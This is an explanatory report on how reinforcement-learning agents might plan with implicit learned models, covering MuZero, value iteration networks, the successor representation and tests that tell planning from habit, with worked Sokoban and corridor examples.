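# Planning with an implicit learned model, and what it means for agency

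## What does it mean to plan with an implicit model?

A system plans with an implicit model when it chooses an action by working out where that action and later ones would lead, without having a separate part for predicting its surroundings. A conventional chess program has such a part, the code for the rules, which it runs to find the position each move would produce. A neural network that learns only from wins and losses has no such part. If it looks ahead at all, its knowledge of how moves change the board lies in the same numerical weights that pick the move. This kind of planning is studied in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from rewards. It interests AI safety researchers because planning is one of the abilities that may turn a capable system into one that pursues goals.

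In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the safety researcher Richard Ngo considered how likely it is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level, would be an agent with its own goals. He thought it was "not abstract enough" to reason from guesses about how developers will train AGI, and in particular whether they will give it a model of its environment, because nobody understands cognition and learning well enough to infer them from such design choices. He predicted that AGI trained without a model "will end up planning using an implicit model anyway", and that if developers do train it with a model, that model will be so abstract and hierarchical that the architecture will reveal very little about the cognition inside.

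The prediction is conditional, and it concerns systems far more advanced than those of 2020. Ngo gave no mechanism for it in that passage and cited no experiment. He claimed only that one cannot tell from the name of a training method what the finished system does when it acts, not that learning from reward always produces planners. In the same essay, he guessed that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, were competent without understanding how their actions served their objectives, and he argued that agency arises only where training selects for it.

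### States, actions and a small puzzle

A reinforcement-learning problem has an agent and an environment. At each step, the agent takes an action *a* in the environment's current state *s*. The environment then moves to a new state *s′*, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The transition function P(*s′*|*s*,*a*) gives the probability of arriving in *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*. For planning, a model is knowledge of this function.

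The agent's policy, π(*a*|*s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. (Where the agent sees only part of the state, the policy depends on the history of its observations instead.) The return from time *t* is the sum of rewards from then on,

G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …,

where the discount factor γ, at most 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from it under its current policy.

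Much of the research on implicit planning uses Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes in a warehouse. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid. When it moves into a square that holds a box, it pushes the box one square onward, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The level is solved when every box is on a target. The agent cannot pull boxes, so some pushes are irreversible and leave the level impossible to solve. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for solving it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses eight-by-eight boards with four boxes and four targets.

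A room of three squares by three, with solid walls all round it, is enough to show the difficulty:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | empty | empty | target |
| **Centre** | agent | box | empty |
| **Bottom** | empty | empty | wall |

The target is one square to the right of the box and one square up, and the agent stands just left of the box. Pushing right, the obvious move, would halve the box's distance to the target but make the level unsolvable. The box would be stuck against the right-hand wall, because the agent could only push it up from the square below, which is also a wall. The solution is to move down, right, up (pushing the box to the top row), left, up, and right (pushing it onto the target).

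In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) gave their Sokoban agents 10 points for completing a level, 1 for getting a box onto a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.01 for every step, with a limit of 120 steps. With γ = 1, the six-move solution earns 10 + 1 − 0.06 = 10.94. An agent that starts by pushing right gets only step penalties until time runs out, for a total of −1.20. The immediate reward for the first move is −0.01 in either case, so an agent that avoids the trap must use something that reflects the later consequences.

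### How a system learned, and what it does when it acts

That something could be a plan, but it could also be a value estimate or a habit shaped by past experience. Two distinctions are often confused here, one about training and the other about what the agent computes when it chooses.

Model-free reinforcement learning trains a policy from reward alone. In the method that Guez and colleagues used, the weights of the network shift after each action in proportion to

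(g_t − v(h_t)) ∇ log π(a_t|h_t).

Here h_t is the history of observations, g_t is an estimate of the return based on the rewards that followed, and v(h_t) is the return the network had predicted. The last factor is the direction of weight change that makes the chosen action more probable. Actions that turn out better than expected therefore become more likely, and those that turn out worse become less likely. Nothing in the formula compares a predicted board with the board that came next. Model-based reinforcement learning, by contrast, includes a predictor of the environment, which the designers either supply or train.

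An agent can use a predictor in two ways. In decision-time planning, the agent uses it to work out and assess future actions before taking the present one. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, does this with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. In background planning, the predictor generates simulated experience during training, and the policy learns from it. After training, the policy can act without simulating anything because, as Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, the optimisation has already gone into its parameters.

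The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes decision-time planning as slow but flexible, since one model can serve any reward function. If the target in the small room moved to another corner, a decision-time planner could use the same knowledge of pushing to find a new route, while a policy that had learned the old route would need more training. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that decision-time planning does worse than background planning in the classical versions of the two methods, but can match or beat it in the modern versions when the agent must also learn its model or transfer to a new task.

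So a system can be trained with a model and still act by reflex. Ngo's prediction concerns the reverse case, a system trained without a model that still plans at decision time. Earlier definitions of planning largely excluded this case. Bush and colleagues point out that these definitions presumed an explicit world model, which a model-free agent lacks by definition. They relaxed the requirement so that the agent must predict the consequences of future actions but may do so by any method. Researchers still disagree about what else planning requires.

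### From explicit to implicit

An explicit model is a separate component that a planner can query. It takes a state and an action and returns the predicted result, which doesn't have to be in a form a person would recognise. MuZero's learned model predicts in an internal code and doesn't reconstruct the board, but it counts as explicit because the tree search can query it for the result of a given move.

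An implicit model is knowledge of dynamics spread through a network's weights and activations, with no separate component to query. Explicit and implicit models are two ends of a range. Guez and colleagues describe networks in between, whose architecture mirrors the structure of a search tree, a forward simulation or a dynamic-programming calculation, but which learn what to compute from reward alone. An engineer can identify where prediction should happen in such a network, but the values computed there may not be predictions. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this area "implicit model-based RL" and treats it as an end-to-end alternative to first learning a model and then planning with it.

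*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes explicit models, which simulate future trajectories, from implicit ones, which hold knowledge in the geometry of their representations and replace simulation with inference over those representations. This distinction seems too neat, because a network with no separate simulator might still step through future positions one after another in its activations. Experiments are needed to find out whether any network does this.

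Another difficulty is the phrase "world model", whose meaning Zhu calls "surprisingly ambiguous". He finds it applied to predictors of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model of the world. His own definition includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) sets a stricter test for what counts as a representation but requires less content. A network can pass by representing the current state of the world, even if it can't simulate the results of actions.

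The difference between those usages matters for planning, which requires representing both the current state and how actions change it. A Sokoban network whose activations record where the boxes are has a world model in Li and colleagues' sense, but it may not represent what a push to the right would do.

### Three ways to choose the same move

Suppose that three systems face the small room and all of them move down, which is correct.

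The first is a lookup table. The room has eight open squares, so there are 8 × 7 = 56 ways to place the agent and the box, and the table lists an action for each. It contains no transitions and doesn't compare possible futures. Whoever filled it in may have planned, but using it only requires looking up an action. The method also quickly becomes impractical as levels grow. On an open board of 64 squares, four boxes and an agent can be arranged in about 38 million ways for a single layout of targets, and every new level changes the positions of the targets and walls. Guez and colleagues chose domains with procedurally generated levels like these because an agent cannot solve them by memorising which action goes with which observation.

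The second system is a planner with a simulator. It simulates pushing right, and then each move that could follow. Only seven positions are reachable, which differ only in where the agent stands, and none of them solves the level. The planner rejects the push, tries the other opening moves and finds the six-move solution. We can inspect every part of this process: the simulator, the candidate action sequences and the comparison between them.

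The third is a neural network produced by model-free training. It receives the board, performs many multiplications and additions, and outputs a high probability for "down". It may have traced the consequences of pushing right, or it may have learned a rule of thumb, such as never to push a box into a corner unless the corner is a target. With that rule, the network could avoid this trap without looking ahead at all.

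Changing the puzzle only partly helps to distinguish planning from habit. If the bottom-right square becomes open floor, the tempting push becomes the best one, and the level takes four moves: right, down, right, up. The old table still returns "down", while the planner, with its simulator updated, finds the shorter solution. But the rule of thumb no longer forbids the push either, so a network that follows the rule and a network that plans may well behave alike on both levels. Better behavioural tests can separate some habits from some plans, but examining the network's internal computation is more direct.

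### Reading a network and changing it

A network's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations, the numbers its units compute, depend on the input. If the network forms a plan for a particular board, the plan should therefore leave traces in the activations. To look for them, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations to predict a fact chosen in advance, such as the direction in which the agent will next push the box off a given square. A linear probe scores each possible answer *k* with a weighted sum of the activations, w_k · g, where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of learned weights, and picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one might work out the answer itself from more basic information in the activations.

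Even a simple probe can succeed just because the fact it looks for was already plain in the input. Li and colleagues give the example that counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear map of relations such as that between countries and their capitals, before any network has processed them. They therefore call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could recover it directly from the input. Bush and colleagues guard against the same problem by training baseline probes on the raw Sokoban board and checking how much better probes trained on the network's activations do.

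A probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present. The network may not use it in any later computation. In 2017, for example, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose activation matched the best systems of the time at predicting whether the reviewer was pleased. A reader can decode the sentiment from that unit, but later work questioned how much the unit contributes to the network's predictions, and Li and colleagues regard the results as unclear.

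To test whether a network uses the decoded information, researchers change its activations or weights while keeping the input fixed, and check whether its behaviour changes as their account of the network predicts. The change must match the prediction because scrambling enough activations will alter any network's output. In the small room, the experimenter would find the activation pattern that a probe decodes as "the box will go up" and overwrite it with the pattern for "the box will go right". If the agent now walks into the trap even though the board hasn't changed, the decoded information was influencing its moves.

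## How can a network come to plan without a separate model?

Learning agents differ in how much of their planning engineers write by hand. At one extreme, engineers write the whole search procedure, and the agent has to learn only the model. At the other, they provide an ordinary recurrent network, which feeds its earlier activations back into itself, and the network has to learn any planning from reward. The designs in between show how learned weights can replace parts of a hand-written planner.

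### MuZero: a hand-written search over a learned model

MuZero keeps the search and learns the model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it on three board games and 57 Atari video games without giving it the rules. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, had used the real rules to look ahead. MuZero has three learned functions instead:

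s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns the observations so far into a hidden state, a list of numbers. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f uses a hidden state to estimate which actions are promising (p) and how much reward will follow (v). The superscript k counts imagined steps, so the whole calculation can run without making a move in the real game.

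The search grows a tree from s⁰. In each simulation, it walks down the tree and at every node takes the action with the highest score,

Q(s,a) + c · p(a|s) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q is the average return the search has found through that action, N is the number of times it has tried the action, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours actions that have turned out well, and the second favours actions that the policy rates highly but the search has seldom tried. When the walk reaches an untried action, g computes a new hidden state, f estimates its value, and that estimate updates every node on the path. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then chose its real action according to how often the search had tried each one.

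For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, runs g forward along the actions that the agent really took, and compares its predictions with what followed. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

l_t = Σ_{k=0…K} [ lʳ(u_{t+k}, rᵏ) + lᵛ(z_{t+k}, vᵏ) + lᵖ(π_{t+k}, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²,

with K = 5. Here u is the observed reward, z is a return built from real rewards and a later search estimate, and π is the distribution over actions that the search recommended. The last term, with its own constant c, keeps the weights θ small. No term compares a predicted board or screen with the real one, so the hidden states can take any form that helps to predict reward, value and policy.

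MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi. In Go, it also played as well as a search that used the true rules when both had ten seconds per move, even though its searches during training took about a tenth of a second. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces MuZero's influence on later methods for stochastic environments, complex action spaces and learning from stored data.

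### What the model has to get right

If a model doesn't have to reproduce the world, what does it have to reproduce? Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formal answer. It uses the Bellman operator, which takes a guess v at the value of every state and returns a new guess that looks one step further ahead:

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s,A) + γ v(S′) ].

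The expectation averages over the actions A that the policy π might take in s and over the states S′ that might follow. A learned model has its own version of this operator, T̃_π, which uses predicted rewards and transitions. The model is value equivalent to the environment, with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱.

Suppose a Sokoban warehouse contains a lamp that flickers at random and affects nothing else. A faithful model has to predict the lamp, but a value-equivalent model can leave it permanently off if no function in 𝒱 depends on it. A planner that uses only functions in 𝒱 will get the same results with either model.

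The definition becomes stricter as Π and 𝒱 grow, and when they include every policy and every function, only a perfect model satisfies it. Grimm and colleagues also showed that, if the rewards are known, *m* suitably independent policies and *k* independent functions leave a set of transition models with dimension at most |S|(|S||A| − *mk*), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. In a world with five states and two actions, the transition probabilities start with 40 free dimensions. Two policies and three functions leave at most 20, and two policies and five functions leave none.

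A network with limited capacity can therefore gain by ignoring the lamp. Grimm and colleagues proved that fitting the most likely transitions can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network could represent one. In their experiments on two small grid games and a pole-balancing task, value-equivalent models generally led to better policies than models fitted to the transitions, especially when capacity was low.

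MuZero's loss approximates this principle but does not guarantee it. The follow-up *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) developed a version that requires only that the model give the correct long-run value of each policy, and showed that a simplified form of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error by that standard. But MuZero trains on games that its earlier policies played, so its model can be accurate for those policies and wrong for others.

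### How well MuZero's model works, and what its planning adds

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested MuZero's model on unfamiliar behaviour. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, 30 on Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For many sequences of actions, they compared the discounted reward the model predicted with the reward the sequence would really earn. The errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew with the number of steps, even for MuZero's own behaviour. They were also larger for sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training gave very inaccurate predictions for the better policies that the same agents later learned. This limits planning, because a search cannot identify a better policy if the model scores that policy wrongly.

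He and colleagues then removed the learned policy's guidance from the search and replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model. This search worked with the true rules. With MuZero's model, it worked to some degree in Cart Pole and failed completely in the other two environments. The policy normally saves time and also steers the search towards familiar actions, where the model is most accurate. He and colleagues speculated that the model helps mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies. (They call such models "implicit" because they aren't trained to predict observations, but this report uses the word in a different sense.) But they tested only three environments, all deterministic, and the result with long searches in Go suggests that a MuZero model can sometimes support much more planning than it had in training.

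A separate question is when the planning pays off. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, switched parts of MuZero's search on and off in eight tasks, among them Sokoban and Go on a nine-by-nine board. They scored an untrained policy as 0 and full MuZero as 100 per cent:

| Where the agent used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
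| Nowhere (one-step lookahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions at test time | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training. By the end, the policy network could do nearly as well without search on most tasks. Only Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, gained a lot from search at test time. Schrittwieser and colleagues had noticed the same thing in Atari, and suggested that the raw policy had "learned to internalise the benefits of search".

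That phrase could describe two outcomes. The policy network may have stored good responses that an earlier search found, or it may have learned its own way of looking ahead, spread over its layers. The scores are compatible with both. Hamrick and colleagues leaned towards the view that even Sokoban may not require as much sophisticated reasoning as people assume.

Their other tests show how much a planner relies on its learned policy and value estimates. When they replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which expands every action regardless of how promising it looks, performance collapsed, even when the real simulator supplied the transitions. The value estimates were unreliable for positions the policy would seldom reach. In unfamiliar mazes in a small version of Pac-Man, search with the real simulator helped somewhat, but the gains levelled off well below the score that training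 directly on those mazes would have produced. An accurate model didn't make up for policy and value estimates that generalised badly.

### Value iteration in a five-cell corridor

MuZero's search is still an ordinary program outside the network. Other designs put the planning algorithm inside, and the simplest algorithm to put there is value iteration. It starts with a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly applies

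V_{n+1}(s) = max_a [ R(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V_n(s′) ].

Unlike the Bellman operator above, this update takes the best action in each state instead of following a given policy.

Consider a corridor of five cells with the goal at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right. Entering the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, all other moves earn 0, and γ is 0.9. Since each move has a certain result, the update reduces to V(s) = max over a of [r + 0.9 V(s′)]. If every value starts at zero and each sweep updates all the cells at once, the values develop as follows:

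| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sweep 1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Sweep 2** | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| **Sweep 3** | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| **Sweep 4** | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The goal's influence spreads by one cell per sweep. In the first three sweeps, moving left and moving right from cell 1 both score 0, so the scores give an agent there no reason to prefer either direction. In the fourth, moving right scores 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 while moving left still scores 0, and further sweeps don't change any of the scores.

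A neural network can carry out these sweeps with a convolution, which slides a small set of weights, called a kernel, over its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. For the action "right", the kernel adds the reward for entering the next cell to the right to 0.9 times that cell's value. A mirror-image kernel does the same for "left". At each cell, the network then keeps the larger of the two results, which completes one sweep. The goal's value has to stay at zero because the episode ends there. Four layers that each perform one sweep, or one layer that runs four times, reproduce the table.

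The number of layers therefore limits how far ahead a network can plan. If each layer passes information only between neighbouring cells, three layers cannot carry information about the goal to cell 1, whatever their weights. A recurrent network can go further by running the same layer again, and it can continue an unfinished calculation after the agent has moved. The limit is on rounds of computation, and a round need not correspond to one move. A layer that pools information from the whole board spreads it faster, and an abstract model might treat the whole corridor as a single step.

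### Networks in the shape of a planning algorithm

In *Value Iteration Networks*, Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) built this calculation into a network and used training to set the weights. A value iteration network (VIN) converts an image of a map into a grid of rewards. It then applies a convolution and a maximum K times, with the same weights each time, and passes the action scores at the agent's position to a small final network that selects the move. Every operation is differentiable, so training can calculate how a small change to any weight would affect the output. This allows the whole network, including the planning steps, to learn from examples of good moves or from reward.

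In the main experiment, Tamar and colleagues trained the networks on demonstrations of the shortest path across grids with random obstacles, then tested them on new maps. They set K in proportion to grid size so that information from the goal could reach every cell. On eight-by-eight grids, the VIN reached the goal on 99.6 per cent of maps and an ordinary convolutional network on 97.9 per cent. On 28-by-28 grids, the figures were 97 and 74.2 per cent. Training from reward gave a similar pattern on 16-by-16 grids, where the VIN succeeded on 82.5 per cent of test maps and the convolutional network on 33.1 per cent.

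The VIN's internal model of the grid was inaccurate. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) points out that a convolution has the same transition probabilities at every position, so its kernels cannot represent a wall that blocks movement in one place and not another. The trained VIN compensated by assigning strongly negative rewards to obstacles, so its values rose towards the goal along routes that went around the walls. A researcher who looked only for correct transitions inside such a network might wrongly conclude that it did no useful planning.

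*Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) reports that a VIN trained with Tamar and colleagues' method often got stuck at local peaks or dips in its value map and stopped moving.

The predictron, which Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2016), in *The Predictron*, introduced, builds in less. It has no grid and no sweeps, only an abstract model that the network runs forward several times in its hidden state. Each step produces an internal reward r, an internal discount γ and a value estimate v. After k steps, the predicted return is

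gᵏ = r¹ + γ¹(r² + γ²(… + γᵏ⁻¹(rᵏ + γᵏvᵏ)…)).

The network combines the estimates for different values of k using learned weights, so it can rely on more steps for some inputs than for others. Training only pushes these estimates towards the true return, so the internal steps need not match real time. A single step could represent the agent moving to the end of a corridor.

In one test, the predictron had to mark every cell that a fixed policy would visit in a random 13-by-13 maze. The training examples showed which cells were visited, but not in what order. Yet the network's successive steps filled in the path outwards from the starting point, often several moves at a time, and the network used fewer steps for easier paths. Silver and colleagues described this as sequential plans emerging spontaneously, which seems too generous because the policy was fixed and the network had no actions to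 choose between. But the result shows that training on outcomes alone can produce a step-by-step calculation.

*TreeQN and ATreeC* (2017) added the choice of actions. TreeQN is structured as a search tree. It applies a learned transition function for each possible action, repeats this to a fixed depth, and passes reward and value estimates back to the root to score the actions available now. ATreeC uses the same tree to produce a policy. On a box-pushing task and a set of Atari games, both did better than comparable networks without the tree. The paper leaves "encouraging the transition functions to produce interpretable plans" to future work, so the tree structure did not by itself guarantee plans that a person could read.

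Grimm and colleagues conjectured that value equivalence captures how VINs, the predictron, TreeQN and MuZero all learn their models. These designs differ in which policies and value functions they train on. Only MuZero includes many of both, which may help explain its stronger performance.

### Between stored values and a full model

An agent can also keep some knowledge of where its behaviour leads without doing any sweeps or search. The successor representation, which *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) credits to Peter Dayan's work of 1993, stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state, with later visits counting for less:

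M(s,s′) = E_π[ Σ_{t≥0} γᵗ 1(s_t = s′) | s₀ = s ].

The term 1(s_t = s′) equals 1 if the agent is in state s′ at time t and 0 otherwise. If r(s′) is the average immediate reward that the agent collects from s′, the value of a state is

V(s) = Σ_{s′} M(s,s′) r(s′).

In the corridor, an agent that starts in cell 1 and always moves right has the entries 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 for cells 1 to 4. Only the move out of cell 4 earns a reward, so the value of cell 1 is 0.729 × 1, the same value that value iteration reached in its fourth sweep. If the reward rises to 10, one multiplication gives the new value, 7.29. An agent that stored only the old value would have to learn the new one from more experience.

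The representation adapts less well to other changes. If a wall closes the corridor between cells 3 and 4, M still predicts that the agent will reach cell 4, and the value of cell 1 stays at 0.729 until new experience corrects the entries. M also depends on the policy that produced it. Suppose the reward moves to cell 1. An agent that always moved right never reached cell 1 from cells 2, 3 or 4, so M gives it a weight of zero from each of them, and an agent in cell 3 finds no value in either direction. In simulations in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), an agent similarly failed to adapt to a large reward in a corner that its old policy was unlikely to reach. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) explains more generally that a new reward usually changes the best policy, and M alone cannot determine the new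 one.

Psychologists have used these differences to study human planning. In an experiment by Momennejad and colleagues, reviewed in *Predictive representations* (2024), people learned sequences of states that ended in payments. The experimenters then either swapped the payments or changed which states led to which endings, without showing people the starting states again. People adjusted to both changes, but significantly better to the swapped payments, which suggests that they combine a successor representation with a full model. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) complicates that interpretation because it reproduced people's partial success with changed transitions using only a successor representation that tracks uncertainty.

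The successor representation summarises the long-run results of one policy. It doesn't give the result of an arbitrary action, so it isn't a model in the sense used here. It matters for the study of planning because an agent that has it can respond immediately to a new reward without working through future actions.

### Why reward alone might produce planning

Built-in planning structure can help an agent, but it can also suit the task badly. In Sokoban, the DRC of Guez and colleagues, a recurrent network with no special planning structure, solved 99 per cent of test levels after a billion training steps, against 57 per cent for ATreeC and 56 per cent for a VIN. Some recent systems are instead trained to predict, such as the "world-action models" Zhu describes, which learn to generate actions and predict future observations through shared representations or linked objectives. Their training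 directly encourages knowledge of dynamics. A network like the DRC isn't trained to predict future observations, so any planning it does must have developed because it earned more reward.

An ordinary recurrent network with convolutions would plausibly learn to plan without a separate model. It can represent something like value iteration, since the corridor requires only one local operation, repeated. Memorising the right moves is impractical when levels keep changing. Tamar and colleagues accept that a purely reactive policy could do it in principle, but think it would need too much training data. A change in the weights that helps the network pass value from one cell to the next can improve its moves on many maps at once, not only on one map as memorising would.

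Tamar and colleagues found some evidence that sharing weights across planning steps helps a network learn to plan. When they gave each of the VIN's K planning layers its own weights, the network could still compute everything it could before, but it had to learn the same operation K times. When both versions were trained on a fifth of the data, the network with separate weights succeeded on 91.9 per cent of 16-by-16 grids, compared with 98.2 per cent for the one with shared weights. Recurrent networks share weights across their steps automatically.

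Irreversible mistakes strengthen the pressure to plan. Under the Sokoban rewards in Guez and colleagues' study, an agent loses 0.02 by stepping the wrong way and coming back. In the small room described earlier, it loses 12.14 by making the wrong first push, about 600 times as much. Since bigger surprises produce bigger weight changes, model-free training responds most strongly to the decisions where looking ahead would have helped. The agent is also penalized for each move but not for the calculations it makes before moving.

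Planning could also develop gradually. A network that performs one sweep of the corridor makes the right choice in cell 4, one that performs two sweeps also makes the right choice in cell 3, and so on. Each added sweep increases reward before the network learns the next, so it does not have to learn to plan all at once.

This argument is weakest in its step from generalising to planning. A network with too many levels to memorise needs a method that works on new levels, but good rules of thumb might be enough. In one of Tamar and colleagues' experiments, networks had to follow links through a simplified Wikipedia to a target page. Starting from the home page, where the category names already indicate the route, a VIN succeeded on 1,030 of 2,000 searches and a reactive network on 1,025. Starting from random pages, which may require going back up before going down another branch, the VIN succeeded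 on 346 of 4,000 and the reactive network on 304. Planning made a clear difference only where local clues could mislead. Training on reward would therefore favour planning most in tasks where simple rules often fail and failure loses a lot of reward.

A network that can represent a planning algorithm will not necessarily learn it. The convolutional network that scored 33.1 per cent on the 16-by-16 grids had the same maps and rewards as the VIN, although its three convolutional layers may have been too few for planning far ahead. If a network did learn to plan from reward alone, it would probably represent the environment's dynamics unevenly. MuZero's model is explicitly trained to predict rewards and values, yet it is least reliable for actions that MuZero seldom takes. A network without that training would get even less correction for errors about actions it never takes.

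## How can planning be told apart from a well-trained habit?

To test whether a network that plays well has learned to plan or has only learned many good habits, researchers need a definition of planning. Three groups that studied the DRC, the recurrent Sokoban network, have each used a different definition.

### Three definitions

Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects, arguing that earlier definitions concentrated on the mechanism of explicit look-ahead and neglected the foresight it produces. They looked for three properties in an agent's behaviour. A planner should generalise fairly easily to new situations, because it can work out an answer for a position it has never seen. It should learn from relatively little data, since in chess, for example, the rules are easier to learn than the value of every position. And it should do better when it has more time to think, especially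 where mistakes are irreversible. They therefore tested agents on new levels, trained them on small sets of levels, and gave them extra rounds of computation before their first move.

They defended this approach by asking whether a definition of planning should exclude a deep network trained on examples until it emulates a planner almost perfectly. The answer depends on what the network has copied. If it reproduces only the moves of a planner with a fixed time limit, extra time may not help it, and it could fail their third test. If it also improves with extra time as the planner does, it may well be carrying out a similar computation, and a definition based on mechanism might include it too.

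Bush and colleagues examined the agent's internal workings. They treat a plan as a sequence of possible future actions and set three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. As evidence of evaluation, they look for signs that the agent avoids or improves bad plans. A network that recalled a complete route for a familiar level and followed it would fail the evaluation condition.

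Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, separated having a plan from searching for one. In their terms, a network causally represents a plan if it passes two tests. The first is that a simple model *m*, such as a linear probe, can predict the agent's later actions from its present activations:

a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k) for k > t.

Here z_t is the current activations, s_k is a possible future state of the environment, and a_k is the action the agent takes in that state. Because *m* also receives s_k, it must be too simple to work out a good action from s_k alone. The second test is whether changing z_t changes the agent's later actions as *m* predicts.

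Search requires a network to generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the plan with the highest value. A network could have a plan without searching if it drafted a single route and improved it with rules of thumb. Taufeeque and colleagues think, with low confidence, that the DRC works this way.

The definitions give different verdicts on some simple systems:

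| System | Guez and colleagues | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of moves for one level | Not planning | Not planning | No plan |
| Reflex network with good rules of thumb | May generalise, but gains nothing from extra time | Not planning | No plan |
| Network that recalls a stored route | Not planning, because it cannot handle new levels | Not planning, because it evaluates nothing | Plan without search |
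| Network that drafts one route and corrects it | Planning, if it passes the three tests | Planning, if predicted consequences guide the corrections | Plan without search |
| Tree search with a simulator | Planning | Planning | Plan and search |

### Changing what an outcome is worth

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with animals. Their standard test is outcome devaluation, described in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015). An animal learns that pressing the left lever produces food pellets of one flavour and pressing the right lever produces pellets of another. Away from the levers, the experimenters then make one flavour unpleasant, for example by pairing it with illness. Finally, they let the animal press either lever but deliver no pellets.

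An animal that represents which pellet each lever produces will now prefer the lever for the other flavour. Habit alone would not produce this preference, because pressing either lever produced pellets in the past. Withholding the pellets during the test stops the animal from learning the new values by trial and error, and using two levers controls for a general loss of motivation. Animals typically pass this test early in training, but under some conditions they fail it after long practice. The same lever press can therefore start as a goal-directed choice and become a habit.

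Researchers use a similar test on people. In the Slips of Action task, described in *Exploring Habits in Anorexia Nervosa*, participants learn which responses lead to rewarding pictures. The experimenters then cross out some of the pictures, and participants now lose points if they respond for those. People acting from habit may keep responding even though they know this.

Passing a devaluation test rules out a habit that stores only how much reward each action has produced. It doesn't prove that the agent works through future steps. An agent with a successor representation for each lever would also pass, by multiplying the outcomes it expects from each lever by their new values. The test is also hard to apply to a trained Sokoban network, because its weights are fixed and experimenters can't convey a change in a target's value unless the network's observations include that value.

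### The two-step task

Devaluation changes an outcome's worth once. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task in which outcomes keep changing in worth, so that every trial tests the distinction between planning and habit. Seventeen people each completed about 200 trials. On each trial, they chose between two options, A and B. A led to state *a* 70 per cent of the time and to state *b* otherwise, while B had the opposite odds. In either state they made another choice, which might win money. The chances of winning drifted slowly, but the 70–30 transitions stayed fixed.

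The revealing trials are those on which someone chooses A, lands in *b* against the odds, and wins. Leave the second choice aside and suppose that both states had been worth 0.5, and that the win raises the value of *b* to 0.75. A planner that knows the transitions works out

Q(A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

Q(B) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

and switches to B, which is the likelier way back to *b*. A simple model-free learner credits the option it chose. It raises the value of A, leaves B alone, and tends to choose A again. The two strategies make these predictions about the next trial:

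| Last trial | Simple model-free learner | Model-based planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare transition, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Common transition, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no win | Switch | Repeat |

(These are tendencies, because both learners choose with some randomness.)

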